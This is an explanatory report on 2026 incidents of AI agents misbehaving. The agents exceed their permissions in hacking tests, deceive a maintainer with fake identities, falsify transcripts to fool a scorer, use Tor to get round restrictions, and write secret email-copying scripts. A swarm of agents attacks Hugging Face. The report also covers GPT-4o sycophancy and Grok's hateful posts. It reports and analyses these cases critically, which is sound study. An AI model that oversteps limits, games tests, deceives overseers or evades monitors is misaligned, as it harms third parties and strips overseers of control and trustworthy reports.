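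- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account with no connection to the exercise.

The research model is a good example of misunderstood instructions, since it acted on a false prompt and stopped once it had better information. Mythos 5 received the same false prompt and reached the right answer, but then reasoned its way to the wrong one. To register with PyPI, it had looked for a phone number, tried to get money to pay for one, and finally found an email provider that didn't require one. Anthropic concedes that a human participant would probably have realized by then that the package was real.

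Opus 4.7 came closest to knowingly exceeding its permission. Anthropic's defence is that the model assumed the real company was part of the challenge. But Anthropic reports that rationalization in only two of the four runs, and later uses it to explain every run that continued. In September, Anthropic judged this analysis to have been biased.

The behaviour occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. This rate is a poor measure of what a model does when it reaches a real target, because most of the runs presumably never led to one. In the runs that did, Opus 4.7 carried on four times out of four. The Hindustan Times describes a further incident, which Anthropic disclosed later, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort had failed. Because the model tried to stop, this incident is mainly evidence of a badly designed test.

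A more troubling case comes from AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), which covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July 2026. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyber misuse. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs between them.

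In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

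Incompetence alone doesn't explain an agent that sustains such a plan. Misunderstanding was part of it. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution within its scope, and nobody had told it to leave the public alone. But in other runs it overstepped even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. AISI can't say when the agent realized it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier calls this conduct "genie behavior", after the genie of folklore who grants a wish as worded, to the wisher's regret.

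The agent lied to a maintainer who stood between it and its goal, but the exercise had asked it to act as an attacker, a role that involves concealment. Nothing in AISI's account suggests that it tried to hide from AISI. It used Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site hosting the code, and this set off AISI's alarm. Deceiving strangers to finish a task is serious, but an agent trying to escape control would have to deceive the people in charge of it.

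The ten runs are also not independent evidence. One agent left public messages on GitHub that offered to work with others on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity.

A smaller episode at OpenAI is a clearer example of concealment. Denar's *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор*, a Macedonian summary of a Science Focus article, reports that an OpenAI agent that could not find a source for its answer put a file online and then presented it as evidence. The agent was not playing an attacker, and its deception was aimed at the person who would read the answer. Omissions are harder to interpret. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a research agent spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left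 the spending out of its report. That agent may have been hiding the spending or may just have written a poor summary, whereas planting a source makes sense only as a way to make an answer look supported.

The Daily Caller News Foundation also mentions that Google's Gemini agents played a part in an unsanctioned attempt to hack a nonprofit. Without the agents' instructions and logs, the attempt could have been misuse, a misunderstanding or a deliberate overstep, so it should hardly change anyone's estimate of how likely misalignment is.

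### What the counts include

METR began its catalogue of 44 incidents for its Frontier Risk Report on AI agents inside the leading companies in early 2026. In 25 of them the agent both overreached and deceived someone, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs. METR infers that routine monitoring could catch all 44, if companies applied it. But according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside the companies could plausibly have set up a small "rogue deployment", working without any person knowing, and may have had a motive to do so. METR thinks they were far from able to keep one running against a determined effort to shut it down.

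Deception appears in 25 of METR's 44 incidents, but this doesn't mean that over half of agent mishaps involve it. METR includes only cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions, which excludes incompetence and honest misunderstanding. Eighteen cases come from METR's own tests, where it found more than 100 cheating solutions and kept the most interesting. Another 24 come from public documents, including 21 from the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Companies gave METR the last two anonymously. Anthropic's share reflects how much it discloses, so it can't be used to rank developers. Claude Opus 4.7 helped score the incidents, seven of which came from its own system card. METR adds that companies may have missed or withheld much worse cases.

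Counts from public use have a different bias, because people who have just read about rogue agents are more likely to notice and post about incidents with their own. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, the Hindustan Times reports, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March. Those 30 days included the disclosure of the Hugging Face attack and the announcements by Anthropic and AISI. This count, like the one in *Scheming in the wild*, also lacks a total number of agent tasks to compare it with.

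### The email scripts

OpenAI disclosed a case in November 2026 that is hard to place in any of the four categories. KIberblick's *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (2026), a German account of OpenAI's report, dates the event to a training run on 17 October. An internal research model was supposed to write a document about health and fitness priorities. Midway through, it compacted its context into an accurate summary that still described the fitness document. The model nevertheless looked for a script about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned. When it found none, it assumed that a "colleague" had reset the environment, and wrote scripts that would secretly copy an outgoing email to an address nobody had asked for.

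An OpenAI agent wrote scripts to secretly blind-copy emails, and in its reasoning it called the recipient an "attacker". Schock (2026), in *OpenAI-Agent baute Skripte für heimliche Mail-Blindkopie*, stresses that the agent kept going after it had seen its real task. The agent never ran the scripts or sent an email, and OpenAI's automated monitoring caught the case.

Yue's explanation for what happened to her inbox doesn't work here, because the summary had kept the instructions. The agent's own word for the recipient suggests that it knew it was doing something wrong, and sending hidden copies is a form of concealment. But it is hard to name an aim that the scripts would have served, since no attacker existed and the agent gained nothing. OpenAI says the behaviour may come from training models to resist prompt injections, which are hidden instructions that outsiders plant in the material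 an agent reads. Such training might well include many examples of attackers trying to redirect email, and the agent may have copied what the attackers did. If so, the scripts are a product of that training and not evidence of a scheme.

### Whether failures become incoherent

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, argue that on long, hard tasks this kind of aimless failure is typical. They ask what share of a model's errors comes from consistently getting the same wrong result, and what share from getting different results each time. To find out, they give a model the same question at least 30 times. Bias measures how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how widely individual answers scatter around that average:

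error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

The table applies these formulas to a question with four options, using illustrative figures. The error measure is squared differences, one of three that Hägele and colleagues tried.

| 100 answers to the same question | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 on one wrong option | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 right, 60 on one wrong option | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.4 |
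| 40 right, 20 on each wrong option | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.6 |
| 99 right, 1 on a wrong option | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 0.99 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 family on programming tasks and on questions about science, general knowledge and safety. In every setting, error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the team also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts that ran longer than usual were less consistent than shorter ones but about equally accurate.

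Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent in their errors on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the second trend noisy. They also trained small models to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias shrank faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily. From these results, the team predicts that the failures of advanced systems will be more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

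Critics on the online forum LessWrong attacked both the measure and the conclusion. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, pointed out that a model with almost no bias and slightly more variance counts as highly incoherent, though it hardly ever fails. The last row of the table describes such a model. It also shows that the measure can't distinguish rare but consistent misbehaviour from noise, since a model that does the same harmful thing in 1% of its attempts scores 0.99 for incoherence.

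RobertM also objected that most of the experiments showed consistency holding steady or improving with size. In a reply to the post, the team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of its claims about superintelligence went too far, and it revised its blog post. It defended the result on size, arguing that more capable systems were less coherent in two of its three main settings. But those two settings were the small imitation models and a survey in which people ranked the intelligence and coherence of animals, organizations and AI systems. The third setting used ordinary language models, and its results were mixed.

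*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the effect of length. Longer reasoning can make more of the wrong options look plausible. The effect would then be a property of the questions and reveal little about the models.

Defending its approach more broadly, the team argues that measured trends in simple systems predict advanced ones better than thought experiments do. It adds that companies train models to make fewer errors, but not to make the remaining errors more or less consistent. RobertM replies to this kind of reasoning that companies are working hard to build systems that solve difficult problems over long periods, which requires them to stay on course. An earlier version of the theory also allowed that an incoherent system could be dangerous. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one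 of the paper's authors, suggested that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. By that formula, a system with ten times the capability and half the coherence of another is five times as effective.

The paper's result doesn't cover the worst test incidents, because its tasks had well-defined right answers. Where the training objective itself is wrong, Hägele and colleagues expect consistent errors to dominate as models improve, because a better model pursues the wrong objective more accurately. A hacking exercise that rewards finding the flag and leaves out the limits is close to that situation. Opus 4.7 did the same thing in all four of its runs, and Mythos 5's oversteps at AISI were all attempts to complete the exercise, so both look more like bias than noise.

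Both views predict more mishaps as tasks get longer, so a rising count wouldn't show which is right. One reason to expect the rise, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), is that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. If mishaps happen because models put the task ahead of its limits, better models should overstep in the same way from run to run and hide it better. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a team at Anthropic, told Science Focus that models could become much better at hiding their actions within 6 to 12 months. If Hägele and colleagues are right, the remaining errors on long tasks should vary from run to run, and combining several attempts should remove many of them, although it can't undo a deletion an agent has already made.

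OpenAI could apply this test to the email case by restarting the agent many times from the moment it compacted its context. If most reruns produced a hidden recipient, training probably caused the behaviour, as OpenAI suspects. If the reruns each went wrong in a different way, or most finished the fitness document, the October run was closer to an industrial accident.

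## The Hugging Face attack and what investigators found

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a hacking test, like the models that overstepped at Anthropic and AISI. But these agents worked as a group, and many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI, which ran the test, calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorization. On 26 August, OpenAI and a team of outside investigators each published a long report. The reports largely agree on the events but differ on the agents' goals.

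### The test and the attack

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can break into software. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", hidden data that proves it got in. Under the instructions, retrieving the flag any other way counts as failure. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking in its products so that it could measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and that it did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

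Many of the tasks had no legitimate solution, because the flaw could not be used to solve them. The test's creators estimated the share at 30 to 40%. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) that no model had ever solved. If both figures are right, models had already passed some tasks that had no legitimate solution.

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work alone and offline, but the isolation failed. The next day, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a note where other agents could find it, asking them for ideas. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used the resulting message board by 13 July. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar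 Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the server programs that process data for Hugging Face's site, and they downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July, a large group of them, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes the company as saying that its engineers later recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions.

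Hugging Face announced on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that an autonomous AI system had carried out the entire intrusion. The company had found no tampering with its public models and did not name a culprit. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to suspicious activity in its own systems, and on 20 July the two companies found that they had been investigating the same credentials. OpenAI made this public on 21 July.

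OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. On 27 June its staff traced an alert to agents that were using an internal service as a message board, and decided that they didn't need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed that service, and engineers found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The engineers rebuilt the service and let hacking tests resume on 7 July. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see how significant the agents' messages were. These lapses raise the estimate of P(not stopped), because Hugging Face ended the attack and OpenAI learned of its agents' part in it a week later.

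### What the agents wanted

Among the first press accounts, Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reported that the models meant to steal the answers to their test. Two days later, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) described pressure on the company to explain what happened. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked for details of the hack and $100 million worth of computing to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

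OpenAI's technical report still gives theft as the motive. It describes the attack as misaligned behaviour in an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents happened to coincide. Figures from the agents' message board support the role of impossible tasks. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. Agents allowed more reasoning also used the board more often.

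OpenAI traces the behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original gained access to the original and copied it. It received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, although the site had no function for that. It took control of the computer it was running on and changed the time directly. When OpenAI's researchers reread the models' reasoning from past training, they found that such cheating had become more common as training went on. Agents had also learned to leave each other messages through improvised channels. OpenAI thinks this grew out of legitimate training in which agents shared work through an approved tool.

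Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had the answers, so stealing them was not the main aim. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check the transcripts of their actions to see how they got the flag. An agent that had seen its flag too early regarded itself as "poisoned". To pass, it would have to fake a legitimate solution and hide that it had already seen the flag, which required knowing how the scorer worked. So agents searched Hugging Face for records of previous tests and for the scorer itself.

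OpenAI's set-up had no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag. Hundreds of agents broke into a company to learn how to deceive a scorer whose existence they had wrongly inferred from a paper.

The two explanations overlap more than this suggests. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When it had to pick each agent's main reason, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. The difference in motive still matters, because an agent that studies the scorer is trying to make its cheating look honest, not just to steal an answer.

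| Question | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agents mainly want from Hugging Face? | Solutions to their tasks | Information about the scorer |
| Did agents alter the records that matter? | No attempt that OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see | Agents falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, in small tests |
| Did the group succeed? | It completed its objectives | It had found no general way past the scorer by 13 July |
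| Where did the behaviour come from? | Training that rewarded cheating and improvised cooperation | Outside the scope of the investigation |

The disagreement over records is the hardest to resolve. OpenAI supplied the transcripts in which Wijk and colleagues found the false entries, and the investigators believed those transcripts were the real record. OpenAI may have had other logs or other runs in mind.

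### Signs of deception

At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and the estimate rose to around 50% under looser criteria. At least 96 agents made the record show a false result for something they had run. The examples Wijk and colleagues found were obvious tests, not attempts to hide a long series of actions, but more skillful falsification would have been harder to find.

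Almost all of this was aimed at software. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks at both companies, but very rarely about deceiving people. They discussed their plans openly in their written reasoning and made no apparent effort to disguise it. In the clearest cases of deceiving outsiders, agents submitted changes to Hugging Face's code with harmless descriptions that hid what the changes were for.

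The investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was a legitimate part of the test. One agent summed up its position: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it.

One agent refused to take part after it saw that another had uploaded harmful files, which it described in its reasoning as malicious activity. Another joined the attack but decided on ethical grounds not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third had gained access to someone's email account and asked the board whether it should write to a researcher to ask for access to private data. Another agent, which had probably helped in the attack too, vetoed the idea because it would amount to manipulating a person, and the third agent complied.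 These exceptions show that the models could recognize a limit and act on it, so ignorance doesn't explain the other agents' conduct.

None of the agents told a human, though the investigators found between three and six that considered doing so. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others reasoned that they had no way to do it, but none looked for a way. Some raised their concerns with the other agents on the message board instead.

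### How far to trust the investigation

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse. OpenAI could also remove confidential details and limited the published report to thirty direct excerpts of the models' reasoning. The investigators say none of the removed information was important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

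The investigators could not run the main model because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. They could not do reruns, so their evidence is a very detailed record of one event.

On their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. On the third visit they had about 1,300, which covered a little over 90% of the activity on the message board, and only then discovered that agents had successfully falsified parts of their transcripts. The two-day investigation originally planned would have missed this, one of the most important findings.

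Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, do most of the reading. Sol made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Its write-up of one of the disguised code changes did not make clear that the change was malicious. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that Sol had misled them on purpose. If Sol was too charitable, the agents behaved worse than the investigators describe, but it may also have exaggerated how skilled and well organized the agents were.

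The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but they accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They acknowledge worrying that harsh findings would discourage companies from inviting investigators in, and say this affected some of their editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Most of the evidence about causes comes from OpenAI's own account of training, which nobody outside the company has checked in the same way.

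### Security failure or misalignment

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, called the event OpenAI's "accidental cyberattack". The label fits. Poor isolation explains how the agents got out, and ignored alerts explain why they had so much time, but neither explains why the agents attacked a company.

Much of what made the attack alarming is weak evidence of misalignment. The damage depended on how well two companies had protected their systems. The 700 attackers were mostly copies of one model that read the same messages and followed each other's example, so they are closer to one observation than to 700. The 90% participation rate covers only agents that had already found the board. OpenAI has not published the exact number of agents it launched, but if it was 20,000, the attackers were 3.5% of the total. Neither percentage shows how often an ordinary agent would attack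 someone, because most agents never had the same opportunity.

The agents' reasoning is stronger evidence of misalignment. Unlike the models in Anthropic's tests, which had a false prompt, the agents at OpenAI had clear instructions, understood them and went ahead anyway. An ordinary security failure also wouldn't explain why they tampered with the record, since an escaped program would have no reason to invent a respectable history. But skeptics would expect some of this from any system trained to get high scores, so deceiving a scorer should count as weaker evidence than deceiving a supervisor.

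Reward hacking alone doesn't explain why agents repeatedly gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others. Some broke the program they were supposed to attack to see whether an easier version would replace it, and one accepted that this would end its own task for good. Many of these volunteers believed they were poisoned or had little time left, so they thought they had little to lose. One hesitated because it still had a very large allowance, then agreed after other agents pressed it. Nobody at OpenAI had asked the agents to serve a collective. If OpenAI is right that this behavior came from training in approved teamwork, it is a clear case of a system applying a trained habit where its developers did not want it.

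The evidence does not show a hidden long-term goal or hostility towards people. Nearly everything the agents did was connected to passing the test or helping others pass it. A leading coordinator appears to have lost interest in Hugging Face once the agents it had assigned found no link to their targets. Agents that volunteered to end their own runs were not trying to preserve themselves. The investigators were not allowed to study whether the agents would have stopped short of more serious harm.

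The most questionable part of OpenAI's explanation is the word "outlier". OODA Loop's *What Happened* quotes a critic who points out that models had already built a message board during training, when there was no hacking test to explain it. OpenAI's own chronology supports this. In May, an agent working on a spreadsheet exercise tried to break through its network restrictions because the exercise depended on files it couldn't open. Four days later, another agent left a note asking for a missing file on proteins. July's full combination of behaviors may have been rare, but the individual behaviors were not. OpenAI concedes that it can't ensure that every training task is solvable, and companies want models that persist for longer and cooperate more.

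On 19 July, a second unreleased model, with different later training, regained administrator access to OpenAI's internal service. It used material that the earlier agents had left behind, so it did not repeat the attack independently, but the incident still counts against the idea that one unusual model was to blame. The behaviour became far rarer when OpenAI later tested its product safeguards. That result is relevant to preventing such attacks, but it doesn't change what the models did without the safeguards.

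### A lesson about criminals from an event without any

OpenAI also warned that criminals and hostile states will adopt groups of agents like this one, and said organizations should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction. OpenAI was drawing a conclusion about misuse from this attack, whereas the GTG-1002 campaign was a case of misuse from which people inferred what a misaligned system could do.

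If agents can break into a company without orders, a criminal with the same agents can order them to do it. But the attack provides no evidence about how many criminals want to do this.

Criminals would also need comparable agents. The July attack used an unreleased model without its usual filters, and some agents had budgets large enough to run for days. Lack of access to such a model is probably a temporary obstacle, because downloadable models closely follow the best closed ones. The cost of running hundreds of agents for days may remain an obstacle for longer.

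Controlling such a group is also difficult. OpenAI wrote that the group had completed its objectives, but although the agents broke in, they failed to get past the scorer. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that overwrote each other's work and impersonated one another by accident, and one that allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky step before going ahead. A thief who wanted only data could have tolerated this disorder, since the agents did get data, but a spy who needed to stay unnoticed could not have, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days. Google's exploit_agent case supports OpenAI's warning about groups of agents, though it involved far fewer than 700.

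## Sycophancy and sudden changes of persona after updates

OpenAI traced part of the Hugging Face attack to training that had rewarded agents for cheating. Fifteen months earlier, in April 2025, a training reward had also had unwanted effects in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, the chatbot began to flatter people, endorse their doubts and encourage rash decisions. In July 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler for part of a day. Both companies said they had not wanted this behaviour. How far the two cases count as warnings about misalignment depends on whether the companies could have known what their changes would do.

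### How approval turns into flattery

A chatbot begins as a model trained to predict text, using a large amount of writing. The developer then fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as good answers written by people. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the score combines many signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

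Language models learn to flatter from users' approval. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people sometimes rated a well-written answer that agreed with them above a correct one, as did the models that developers train to predict people's ratings.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about her plan to leave her job and sell hand-painted umbrellas. A candid answer, which points out that she would need to sell forty a week, scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for approval. A flattering answer scores 0.5 for quality and 0.9 for approval. If w is the weight on approval, then:

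score = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

| Weight on approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Answer that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 | Candid |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.62 | Candid |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.66 | Flattering |

These invented figures show how flattery can appear suddenly. The model starts learning to flatter when the weight passes 0.375. If a developer starts at 0.2, either of two changes that each add 0.1 will do no visible harm alone, but together they raise the weight to 0.4, which is past that point. This can happen without anyone rewarding flattery as such and without the model wanting to please anyone, because training makes the model more likely to write what scored well.

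### The April 2025 update

OpenAI released the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and newer data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

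The update had passed through OpenAI's usual checks:

| Check | What it looked at | Why it didn't stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Stored test questions | Maths, coding, chat and personality | Results were generally good, and no test measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | A well-meaning user who receives flattery is a different problem |
| Expert testers | How the model felt to use | Some said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers |
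| Trial with a small group of users | Ratings, preferences and usage | The users seemed to like it |

The user trial was the check least likely to catch the fault, because it measured whether people liked the answers, and the model was flattering users in ways they liked. The flattery would have looked like an improvement in such a trial however bad it became, at least until users grew tired of it.

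OpenAI published two explanations of the sycophancy. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed it to too much attention to short-term feedback, and OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In the longer one, dated 2 May, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also admitted releasing the model despite its testers' doubts, and committed to treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release. The two explanations are compatible but suggest different remedies. Long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, and someone can be satisfied for months with a chatbot that is bad for them. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and did not describe retraining the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to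 see whether the flattery went away.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's longer account to the report a company writes after an outage, with a "personality bug" as the fault. The model was misaligned, because it was sycophantic and OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for model behavior, has a section against sycophancy. The sycophancy was also a bug, because it came from a mistake in weighting and testing of a kind that engineers know how to investigate. But the evidence doesn't show that the model had goals, because a model can habitually agree with people without planning to win them over.

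### The lawsuits over suicides and delusions

Families and former users have sued OpenAI over outcomes much worse than flattery. Almost everything known about these cases comes from the complaints, which give one side's account.

| Who is suing | What they allege | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 | ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts | Part of a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco |
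| Family of Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15 | ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into conversations that presented death as freedom | Filed in October 2026 |
| Mariah Hill and Garrett Works | Months of manipulation by ChatGPT brought on psychosis | Filed in October 2026 |
| Parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy and died at 31 | GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from seizure medication and urged her to keep it from her doctors | Filed in October 2026 |
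| Estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself | ChatGPT drove him to it | A federal judge let the suit continue in April 2026 |
| Eight US states | OpenAI made false claims of safety and used sycophancy to build dependence | Filed separately on 14 October 2026 |

The California cases share a judge for the stages before trial. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the eight cases described in the plaintiffs' motion claim wrongful death, two of them over minors. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, written by lawyers for some of the plaintiffs, reports that the court found common questions of law and fact. That finding concerns how to manage the cases and leaves open whether the allegations are true. The ruling in the Soelberg case was also procedural. Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*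 (2025) records that the judge doubted a parallel state case would resolve the federal one. In late 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* still described the families as learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

OpenAI denies liability. In the Raine case, it attributed any harm at least partly to Adam Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. "Misuse" here means using a product in a way its maker doesn't allow, so the defence doesn't make his death a case of misuse in the sense that applies to fraud or hacking, where the user sets out to do wrong. In the Wan case, a spokesperson called the death heartbreaking and said that the model involved was no longer available, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After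 ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. In suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues more broadly that ChatGPT is not a product and so can't be a defective one, Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. OpenAI was still asking the court to dismiss those suits on 25 November, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*.

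A plaintiff has to show that ChatGPT caused the harm, but for estimating misalignment it matters more whether the chatbot behaved as alleged and why. Conversation logs can show the behaviour even if no court can say what would have happened without it, but the reason is harder to find. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states present the sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as a way to raise engagement, a charge that states had already made against social media companies. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) summarizes a similar claim in the Habib complaint. If the states are right, the model was doing roughly what the company wanted, and the conflict was between the company and its users.

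The number of lawsuits is weak evidence of how often a chatbot makes someone worse. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning, which at 800 million users is over a million people a week. Some of them would have come to harm whatever the chatbot told them, and others may have found help through it.

Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the flattering update, and Bowen Wan died in February 2026, more than nine months after OpenAI withdrew the update. If the allegations in both cases are true, the version OpenAI restored had a milder form of the same fault. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its consumer app on 13 February 2026, the day after Wan's reported death.

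### Grok in July 2025

Grok answers posts on X, Musk's social network, when users tag it. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and insinuated that people with Jewish surnames were behind anti-white activism. xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped the bot from replying in text.

On 12 July xAI apologized and blamed Grok's instructions. It said a software change late on 7 July had brought old code back into use for about 16 hours. That code included instructions telling Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep its reply engaging. xAI said it had identified these lines through experiments with the instructions, and that the change was unrelated to the underlying model. When a thread already contained hateful posts, Grok followed their lead. On this account Grok was sycophantic too,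 but its developer's instructions had explicitly told it to imitate the posts it answered.

Recent changes to Grok gave reason to suspect that old code was not the only cause. Musk announced on 4 July that Grok had been significantly improved. On 6 July xAI added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, and removed it on 8 July. Outsiders could read the published instructions but could not repeat xAI's experiments on the version of the bot that had failed.

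If the instructions were enough to cause the posts, the lesson is mainly about release control. xAI changed a public chatbot's instructions without adequate testing, and it could fix the problem by deleting a few lines. If training had made the model unusually likely to adopt the persona of a Hitler admirer, deleting the lines removed only one trigger, and another prompt could bring out the same behavior.

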